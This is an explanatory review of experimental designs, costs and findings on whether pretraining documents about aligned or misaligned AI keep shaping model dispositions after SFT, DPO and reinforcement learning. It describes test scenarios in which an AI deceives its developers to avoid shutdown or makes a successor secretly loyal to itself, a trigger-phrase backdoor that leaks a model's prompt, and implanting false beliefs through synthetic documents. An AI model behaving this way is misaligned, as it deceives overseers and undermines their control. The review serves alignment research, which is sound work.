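# Experimental designs for testing whether pretraining interventions persist through later reinforcement learning

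## The training stages and the cost of a full experiment

A pretraining intervention is a deliberate change to the documents on which a language model trains before its developers turn it into an assistant. A model that has trained on thousands of stories about AI systems deceiving their makers may come to predict that an AI behaves that way, and may then behave that way itself when developers cast it as an AI. Developers hope that removing the stories, or outweighing them with documents about well-behaved AI, will give the model a better starting point for later training. That later training is extensive, and in most current models it ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own output. It could erase the effect of the intervention, leave it alone or magnify it. Testing this requires training the model with and without the change and comparing the results, and the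 main obstacle is money.

### The stages of training

A language model begins as a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because its training data contain both patterns.

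The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full record of how it trained its Olmo 3 models, with data and settings for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. Midtraining then applied the same next-token objective to 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering. A further 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle long documents. The midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, which blurs the distinction between a base model and an assistant.

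All training after the base model is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict text, but the text is now example conversations and tasks with the desired responses, which teach it the form of a helpful answer. Preference training uses judgements of which responses are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a second model to predict human judgements and then uses its scores to train the original model. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who build models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference training and go directly to the last stage.

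That last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own responses to a problem, a scorer marks them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the problems come from mathematics or code, a program can check the answers, and the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Unlike in SFT, developers supply only the score, not the text that the model should produce. *What Broke & Why* points out that RL therefore reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. This is a reason to think early data might still matter after RL, because they help determine which attempts the model makes. However, RL may not favour the attempts that the intervention was meant to encourage.

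Commercial pipelines can be much more complicated. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using SFT and then RL. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Testing an intervention in this pipeline would require repeating every stage for each version of the early data.

### Interventions and dispositions

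Developers can change early training data by filtering out whole documents or single tokens. They can also add more of some kind of document, either by repeating existing ones or by having another model write new ones, called synthetic documents. The survey of earlier work in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also covers a project that rewrote unsafe web pages as safer narratives and marked harmful passages with a special tag. Some of this work aims to keep a model ignorant of a subject, but the experiments that matter here aim to shape its disposition, meaning its tendency to act in a certain way when several actions are open to it.

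A coding model that faces a failing test may have the capability to write a program that fakes a pass, and the knowledge that people regard this as cheating. Its disposition is whether it will cheat when the honest solution is hard, which neither the capability nor the knowledge determines. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering such tendencies.

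There is a formal version. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success rises steadily with capability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's capability, b is the difficulty of the item and a is the steepness of the curve. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that tendencies need a different curve, because too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band of values where success is likely. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A timid chooser takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. The researchers also warn that tests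 often confuse capability with tendency when the scenarios vary in difficulty, so they built their own test from easy questions.

A model can know a set of principles without acting on them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow an ethical charter. They later gave it RL on dispatching tasks where the charter and the profit motive favored the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model often reasoned with the charter's concepts, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the more profitable option, a failure that a quiz on the charter would have missed.

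### The ideal experiment

An arm is one version of the training process. The ideal experiment has at least two, a control and a treated arm, which differ only in their early data. A natural design has four arms: ordinary data, data without the unwanted documents, data with extra documents about badly behaved AI, and data with extra documents about well-behaved AI. If one arm gets extra text, the control needs the same amount of unrelated text, because otherwise the experiment partly measures the effect of more training. Baines and colleagues matched their control this way.

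Every arm then goes through the same post-training, including RL. The intervention persists if the arms still differ in disposition afterwards. Suppose that before post-training, a control model takes the harmful option in 40% of test scenarios and a treated model does so in 10%. Researchers want to know how post-training changes that 30-point gap, whether they express it in percentage points or in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not).

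Even with identical RL problems, scoring and number of steps, two arms will train on different text, because each model generates its own responses. This is not a flaw in the design, since an intervention might work precisely by changing which responses get scored. Choosing the training settings is harder. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for SFT alone, and say that RL theory is so undeveloped that they must search for the best settings for a given base model. If a team repeats the search for each arm, post-training is no longer identical. If it tunes on the control and copies the settings, it may put the treated arm at a disadvantage. Fixing the settings before anyone looks at the behaviour seems safer.

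The experiment also needs several training seeds, the random starting choices that make two runs of the same recipe come out slightly differently. With only one run per arm, researchers can't distinguish an effect of the documents from random variation between runs. They should also measure the disposition after each stage. If they test only the final models and find no difference, the documents may never have had an effect, or SFT may have removed it before RL began.

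An experiment close to this design has been run at small scale. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, to compare a model with altered midtraining against a control. Both went through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR with the same settings. The paper studies whether training documents leave detectable traces, which concerns memory rather than disposition, but it shows that a small team can put both arms through every stage.

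### The cost

A simple rule gives the computation that pretraining needs. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the adjustments. So

C ≈ 6 × P × T

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses this rule and credits it to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training therefore needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

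*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of that size takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At its theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chip would finish in about 6,400 hours, so the reported time implies that it ran at roughly 32% of peak. That is plausible, since *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining. It also assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, four arms with three seeds each, or twelve runs totaling 240,000 hours, would cost about $360,000 to $720,000, which an academic group could conceivably raise.

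Many frontier models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and the rule then counts only these active parameters. An illustrative model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a thousand times as many per arm. The table applies the same hours per operation and prices to these larger models, and includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, as a real case in between.

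| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | H100 hours per run | Twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model | 6.9 billion | 0.55 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 | $0.36–0.72 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 million | $150–310 million |
| Illustrative frontier model | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 21 million | $380–760 million |

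For comparison, Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of all its released models in 2024. A company would have to spend roughly that much on a single question about its data, and eleven of the twelve resulting models would have no commercial use.

None of these figures includes post-training, and the rule is a poor guide to how many GPU hours RL takes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements for every stage of Olmo 3. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the RL trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, about a third of 1% of the pretraining total. But RL took 95,900 GPU hours, 9% of the 1.05 million used for pretraining. Most of that time went into generating responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The training GPUs sat idle for about three quarters of the run, waiting for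 those responses.

For the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, SFT, DPO and RL together took about 12,500 hours. Running that recipe twelve times would add 150,000 hours to the small experiment's 240,000. Later training can take a much larger share of the total compute. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and RL on top of an existing open model. At that ratio, the later training uses more than five times as much compute as everything before it.

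A full experiment also needs compute for trial runs. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the 8.3 million GPU hours behind Olmo 3 went into development, meaning failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of alternatives. Researchers can avoid much of this compute by copying a published recipe, but probably not if they design their own RL stage.

### Four ways to spend less

Researchers can insert the documents late, so that all arms share one pretraining run and diverge only in midtraining or in continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of a fully pretrained base model. A billion tokens of continued pretraining on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 36 H100 hours instead of 20,000. This design assumes that documents inserted at the end have the same lasting effect as documents spread throughout pretraining. There is some reason to doubt this. *The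 Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which post-training had more trouble removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites another in which further fine-tuning quickly erased fine-tuned behaviour but not behaviour learned in pretraining. If midtraining resembles fine-tuning in this respect, late insertion will make the effects of early data look less durable than they are. It could also make them look more durable, since the most recent documents may influence the base model's behaviour most.

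Editing a finished model takes even less compute. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that otherwise every change to the early data requires another full round of post-training to see its effect. The common shortcut is synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF), applied here after RL. This assumes that a belief or value installed after RL resembles one that has been through it. Nutter and colleagues instead propose grafting, in which they learn the weight change from the documents on the base model and add it to the post-trained one. Grafting assumes that the changes from the documents and from post-training add up, with neither altering the other. This is a heavy assumption in a study of persistence, because the experiment is meant to test whether RL alters the intervention.

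Using a smaller model assumes that an effect keeps its direction, and ideally its size, as models grow. Developers make the same assumption. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter one. But they chose that recipe by its effect on capabilities, and even for capabilities, they note that very small models score no better than chance on many math and code tests. A small model may also rarely produce a correct answer, or a clever cheat, for RL to reward. An intervention could then appear to persist only because RL had few such outputs to reinforce.

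Finally, researchers can shorten the later training. Baines and colleagues deliberately did this in their main experiments, using a general instruction-tuning stage that had 10% of the tokens of the full Olmo 3 post-training pipeline and left out RLHF and reasoning training. This assumes that the missing stages would not have changed the answer. That assumption may not hold, because when they replaced the last round of SFT with RL, the midtrained motive had much less influence on the model's choices.

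## Pretraining from scratch, and adding the data late

Tice and colleagues did the full pretraining runs that most researchers try to avoid. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models designed to differ only in their training data about AI. They also trained versions that were given the same kinds of documents only near the end of training, so their study is the main evidence on whether adding the data late can substitute for a full run.

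### The four models

All four models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The baseline received this text unfiltered. For the filtered model, the researchers removed every document that matched a blocklist, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced the removed text with repeats of documents that had passed. The other two models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage. The misalignment documents described AI systems that take a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, such as deceiving their developers to avoid being shut down. The alignment documents described AI systems that choose the acceptable action in similar situations, and explained why they avoid the alternative.

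The blocklist removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "transformer". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This excluded much neutral and technical writing as well, so the filtered model's results show the effect of pretraining on almost no text about AI.

To measure disposition, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, or against what the AI's developers want. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action always has some practical attraction for the AI. Each model answered eight versions of every question, using four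 wordings with the options in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

They drew 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts, and generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of these questions. They took the other 1,503 from a textbook and generated no documents for them, so these questions show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

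All four models received the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO on about 270,000 pairs of responses. This followed the Olmo 3 recipe but left out its RL stage.

### What remained after post-training

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The three right-hand columns show results for the article questions after post-training, under different system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

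| Model | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | No system prompt | "AI assistant" prompt | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Alignment documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

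Before post-training, the alignment documents had by far the largest effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, so the models had learned something more general than the right answer to each scenario. The misalignment documents raised the rate to 51% on the article questions and left the textbook questions unchanged. Filtering lowered the rate on both sets, but by much less than the alignment documents did.

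The advantage of the alignment documents survived SFT and DPO, though its size depended on the system prompt. With the prompt that asks for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with alignment documents. The gap between the two models fell from 35.5 points before post-training to 21.7 with no system prompt, 24.2 with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt and 28.6 with the "AI assistant" prompt, so between 61% and 81% of it survived. The "AI assistant" result is arguably the fairest comparison, because the base-model questions also began by telling the model that it was an AI. The prompt mattered even more for filtering, whose 13.8-point advantage fell to 4.1 points without a system prompt but only to 9.6 with the "AI assistant" prompt.

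Post-training made the model with alignment documents slightly worse when it had no system prompt, from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject between the safety training and the test questions. The safety examples in the Olmo 3 recipe mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the test questions are about an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power. If they are right, the experiment shows how well a disposition survives training that mostly concerns something else. It provides less evidence about the effect of later training that directly opposes or reinforces the disposition.

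The baseline may also be easy to beat. The researchers gave the same questions to Olmo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute trained in its own much larger run without special alignment documents. With no system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model with alignment documents. The two models differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but the documents may partly make up for training that a stronger model gets anyway.

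### Why the misalignment documents seemed to help

The model trained on misalignment documents was slightly worse than the baseline before post-training and clearly better after it, at 27% against the baseline's 35% with no system prompt. The same reversal occurred under every system prompt and on the textbook questions, where the figures were 19% and 29%. So the reversal doesn't come from an odd wording or a few unusual scenarios.

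Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier research on toxic text. A model that has read many examples of bad behaviour may form a clearer internal representation of it. Later training can then suppress that behaviour as a unit, which would be harder if the representation were vague.

This explanation has two problems. The safety examples in post-training hardly dealt with deceptive or power-seeking AI, so it isn't obvious what would have targeted the newly distinct behaviour. The change also began too early. During midtraining, this model's rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially within the first 2,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens. Midtraining had the same proportion of misalignment documents as pretraining and no assistant safety training, but it had a higher learning rate, longer documents and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Practice with the question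 format may have changed how the model answered without changing its disposition much. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup and leave the result unexplained.

The result might also be an accident of a single training run. Whatever the cause, it suggests that persistence is hard to predict from the base model. The documents had a small effect in the expected direction there, but the effect changed sign after identical post-training.

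### Adding the documents late

To test late insertion, the researchers started from a checkpoint saved at the end of the baseline's pretraining. In the midtraining-only version, they spread 500 million tokens of synthetic documents through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In the continued-pretraining version, the model finished ordinary midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them the same synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. The original models trained on 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents during pretraining and 500 million during midtraining.

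| Documents | When added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Alignment | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
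| Misalignment | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

In the base models, adding the documents late had a larger effect than including them throughout, for both alignment and misalignment documents. Continued pretraining on alignment documents almost eliminated misaligned choices, and continued pretraining on misalignment documents raised them to 74%. After post-training, the model trained on alignment documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the continued-pretraining model, which had trained on a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment documents do not need to be included from the start.

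That conclusion is reasonable for a developer who wants a better-behaved model cheaply. It is weaker support for using late insertion to study persistence, because the two models reached similar rates from different starting points. The model with documents throughout went from 9.2% to 13.2%, and the continued-pretraining model went from 0.9% to 15.2%. Measured against the baseline without a system prompt, the first kept 61% of its original advantage in percentage points, the second kept 45%, and the midtraining-only model kept 28%. In log-odds, which give more weight to changes near zero, the shares were 61%, 24% and 20%.

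Late documents may produce a strong but shallow effect that further training would keep eroding. In that case, the two models' rates would diverge during an RL stage. Alternatively, this particular post-training may move any model with a good start towards a rate of 10% to 15%, regardless of its exact starting rate, in which case the two models' rates would stay similar. The data fit both explanations, and running an RL stage on the same checkpoints would help to decide between them.

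The results for misalignment documents are stronger evidence against using late insertion as a substitute. The post-trained model was 8 points better than the baseline when the documents were included throughout, but 10 or 11 points worse when they were added late. A team with the resources for only late insertion would have reported that the harm from misalignment documents persists, which is the opposite of the full experiment's result. This is the only place in the study where the two designs could give effects in opposite directions, and they did, though one pair of runs can't show which result is typical.

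### Amount, order, recency and content

Comparing models trained with the documents throughout to models that got them late changes several things at once. The first group trained on more documents, started on them earlier, and had a lower concentration of them near the end. Its ordinary training text was also in a different order from the baseline's, whereas the late versions share the baseline's entire pretraining. Late insertion is the better design in this respect, because it removes a source of random variation.

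The midtraining-only and continued-pretraining versions used the same 500 million tokens of documents, so amount and content are equal. After post-training, continued pretraining did better, with 15.2% against 24.2% for midtraining-only (lower is better). Continued pretraining added the documents later, made them half of the text instead of 1%, and put the model through an extra cycle of high and then falling learning rates. Any of these could explain the difference. The baseline was never trained on an extra billion tokens of neutral text, so the effect of that cycle alone is unknown.

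Comparing the midtraining-only model with the model given documents throughout isolates the effect of the 5 billion tokens in pretraining fairly well, because both models had the same dose in midtraining. Before post-training, the model with the extra documents was slightly worse (9.2% against 6.0%), but after post-training it was 11 points better. This is the best evidence in the study that early documents have an effect that a test of the base model misses. However, that model both saw the documents earlier and saw eleven times as much material, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

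The study lacks an arm that tests for recency. In such an arm, researchers would insert the documents late and then train on several billion tokens of ordinary text before post-training. Losing the effect would point to recency, while keeping it would suggest that the late insertion did little to distort the result.

Readers of an early draft raised a different objection, that the content of the documents may matter more than when they appear in training. The documents described nearly the same situations as the test questions, so a finished base model might do just as well if it trained on all of them at the end. The continued-pretraining version comes close to testing this and gives the objection some support, but it used only a tenth of the material.

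In an additional experiment, Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction in midtraining. One was made up of classic novels and other public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI. It had about 880 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the main alignment documents. Both sets did far worse than the main documents. The researchers acknowledge that the main documents' similarity to the test questions may be the primary reason, but they also note that fiction spends many tokens on plot and scenery. The textbook questions rule out simple memorisation of scenarios but not a narrower kind of learning, since the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format on the same general subject.

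Two other studies control the timing differently. Of the two, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* matches the training data across models more carefully. Its researchers wrote short first-person comments based on a set of principles and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another trained on exactly the same comments only in midtraining, where they appeared with their original documents. The researchers excluded the repeated document text from the loss so that it would not count twice. Both models therefore learned to predict the same set of tokens, and both went through the same SFT.

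When the amount and content of the data were held fixed, its timing made a large difference to values. On two-option moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the early version of the three-billion-parameter model chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining version, which did no better than an ordinary model. Midtraining was as good or slightly better for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The early models also kept their lead on values after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, which hints that the effects of early data last longer.

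This result disagrees with the near-tie in Tice and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the two used different kinds of documents. Documents that closely resemble the test are probably effective even when added late, as is training that mainly strengthens refusals. A broader set of values, taught through comments on all sorts of text, may need more time or more varied contexts. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the SFT examples were written in the same voice as the comments. It was only about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with less training, so an experiment run only at that scale would have shown little effect of timing.

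Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, instead varied when the intervention began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and started adding safety material, such as rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth model trained only on safe text and never received the material. Every treated model kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so all of them had seen it about equally recently.

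The best point in pretraining to start adding safety data depended on the test. With ordinary text generation, models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the most resistant to harmful requests, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics the 20% start did best. Starting at 0% was best with a procedure that discards continuations likely to be harmful. That procedure relies on a warning tag that the model learns to attach to harmful text, and more practice presumably makes the tag more reliable. Sam and colleagues concede that an earlier start also means more safety data, but reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This is a fair answer where the 20% start beat the 0% start with less data, but not where the 0% start won.

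Neither study included RL. They suggest that late insertion is a reasonable substitute when the documents target a specific behaviour and the researchers only care about its final rate. It is a much less safe substitute when the researchers are studying a broad disposition or how quickly later training weakens an effect.

### Limits of the evidence

The biggest gap in Tice and colleagues' study is RL, which they left out to keep the work manageable. An experiment with only SFT and DPO can't show what happens once a model's disposition affects its own training data, as it can in RL. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the study, has since made finding starting points for RL whose alignment lasts through the rest of training a central aim. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the effect of training a larger model on similar documents before RL.

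Each arm also had only one training run. The study's error bars describe variation between the eight versions of a question, not variation between runs.

The questions are a fairly weak measure of behaviour, because a model picks between two described actions and never has to carry one out. All the models were trained on multiple-choice questions in midtraining and again in SFT. This was sensible, because a base model without that training may pick the first option regardless of its content, but it also makes the test more like an exam than a decision. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the questions clearly have a recognisable right answer. A low rate of misaligned answers may therefore mean that the model has learned which answer people approve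 of.

The baseline showed the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. The researchers present the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50%, and position bias pulls any model's score towards that figure. Some of the baseline's 45% may therefore reflect confusion about the question, and the alignment documents may have removed confusion as well as changing a preference. The late misalignment documents are better evidence of a real change in what the model favours, since confusion can't produce a rate of 74%.

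The models also differed slightly in ability. The baseline averaged 49% on seven standard tests, compared with 45% for the model trained with alignment documents throughout. This difference is too small to explain the main result, but it means the arms differed in more than disposition when post-training began. Such a difference would matter more in an RL experiment, since a weaker model earns fewer rewards.

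### Many experiments in one run

Late insertion saves compute by sharing one pretraining run among several arms. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) went further and put ten experiments into a single model. It retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, replacing 1.8% of the text with material for the experiments. One experiment taught the model facts about invented people and things, another added the answers to test questions to the training data, and another trained the model to leak its prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The run took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU hours, compared with 28,800 for ten separate runs.

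For comparison, they used a model trained from the same starting parameters on the same text in the same order, but without the replacements. The ten experiments barely changed the model as a whole. Accuracy on unaffected test questions was 55.2% with the experiments and 55.5% without them. In the same run, they also reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, each of which had used its own training runs.

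The method depends on the experiments leaving one another alone. Let Yᵢ(S) be the measured outcome of experiment i when a model contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In words, it makes no difference to the outcome of one experiment which others are in the run. The effect of experiment i is then simply Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none), which takes two models however many experiments there are.

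Checking every combination of ten experiments for interference would require training 1,024 models. Bordt and Pawelczyk use a smaller test before pretraining begins. They briefly continue training a partly trained model with about 1% of the text replaced by material for one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all ten. They repeat this for each experiment and record the results in a table. The diagonal shows each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other cells show interference between experiments. A final row shows the outcomes when all the material is included together. For their ten experiments, the off-diagonal effects were small and statistically insignificant. They did find interference when they applied the test to standard benchmarks, which they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 points.

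Facts about invented people suit this method because hardly anything else in the model depends on them. Dispositions suit it less well because several sets of documents can affect the same behavior. Suppose documents about honest AI would, on their own, lower the rate of deceptive choices from 40% to 20%, and documents about AI that accepts being shut down would lower it to 30%. A single run with both might give 15%. The formula would then give an effect of 25 points for the honesty documents, when their own effect is 20. If one set of documents described well-behaved AI and the other badly behaved AI, the run would measure only their combined effect.

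Tice and colleagues' results suggest that interference of this sort is large. Alignment documents written for the article questions cut misaligned choices on the textbook questions by 34 points. In a table like Bordt and Pawelczyk's, this off-diagonal effect would be nearly as large as the one on the diagonal. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours or change a large part of the data.

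RL makes the problem worse because two sets of documents that pass the independence test in the base model could still interfere later, if one of them changes which responses RL rewards. Researchers would have to extend the test through post-training, which reduces the saving.

A disposition might still fit into a shared pretraining run if the documents attributed it to a named character rather than to AI in general. One set of documents would describe an invented assistant that never cheats, and another set would describe a different assistant that cheats under pressure. After pretraining, researchers would make a copy of the model for each character and give every copy the same post-training, changing only the assistant's name. This design would need one pretraining run and several RL runs.

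There is some evidence that this could work. The model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained to leak its prompt behaved much like an unaltered one when the trigger phrase was absent, so a behaviour can stay tied to a cue. Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. When they prompted the model to act as that character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline. The main risk is that training on one character affects the others, since a model that reads about one cheating assistant may come to expect cheating from assistants generally. The independence test could measure this effect with little compute, by training the model briefly on documents about one character and then questioning it while it plays each of the others. Filtering would still need separate pretraining runs, because a document removed for one character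 would be missing for all of them.

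## Synthetic documents on a finished model, and grafting

With late insertion, every arm still needs its own post-training. Synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF) on a finished model avoids that step too, and it has become a standard way to give a model a chosen belief or character. Researchers also use it to alter what a model learns from RL and to detect whether a model is trying to please its grader. But SDF is a flawed test of persistence because it adds the documents after the training that their effects are supposed to survive. Grafting is an attempt to correct this without repeating post-training.

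### The procedure

Most recent work follows the recipe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen belief is true. One describes a world where bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F. They then extract a list of key facts from the description. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and expands each type into more specific document ideas. The model writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

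Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a version of this recipe with 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. They trained the model to predict the next token of all this text, as in pretraining, but excluded the tag from the loss. A model trained only on documents about cake temperatures starts to mention them in unrelated conversations, and both additions address this problem. The tag helps because the model learns to raise the subject after the tag and does so less often elsewhere.

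The variety of the documents matters more than their apparent authority. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. Removing credible people and institutions from the documents made little difference. The belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

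All this takes very little money or compute. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80. One pass over 40 million tokens would take a 70-billion-parameter model about 15 H100 hours, assuming six operations per parameter per token, compared with 20,000 for one of Tice and colleagues' much smaller models. Researchers usually train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the existing weights, which also reduces the memory needed.

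The drawback is that a test straight afterwards measures the effect before any later training could weaken it. Researchers could add another round of RL, but the model would start with most of its RL behaviour already in place, so the new round might change much less than the original did.

### How deeply models hold the beliefs

SDF would be of little use in experiments if models merely repeated the documents. Slocum and colleagues tested whether they do, using 24 false facts, most of them implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's post-trained open model. They checked whether the model used a fact in related tasks, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity in response to true statements.

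The model that had learned the wrong cake temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven, and the belief affected its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries. Most of the false beliefs also persisted when the model was told to reason from first principles because some of its training had been false, and after four rounds of argument with a second model. Putting the same false fact in the model's prompt produced similar behaviour in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned the belief under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method that trains a model to adopt whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. The model also abandoned these beliefs more easily in argument than those from ordinary SDF.

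Implausible facts were harder to implant fully. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones usually labelled the implanted facts as true, but one trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods could still identify all but the most plausible.

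These results support using SDF to install facts, but they are weaker evidence about values, since Slocum and colleagues say they did not study beliefs about what is right or desirable. A model that can defend an implanted belief in debate might also lose it after a few hundred steps of RL. Argument leaves the model's weights unchanged, while RL changes them and can do so regardless of whether the belief is true.

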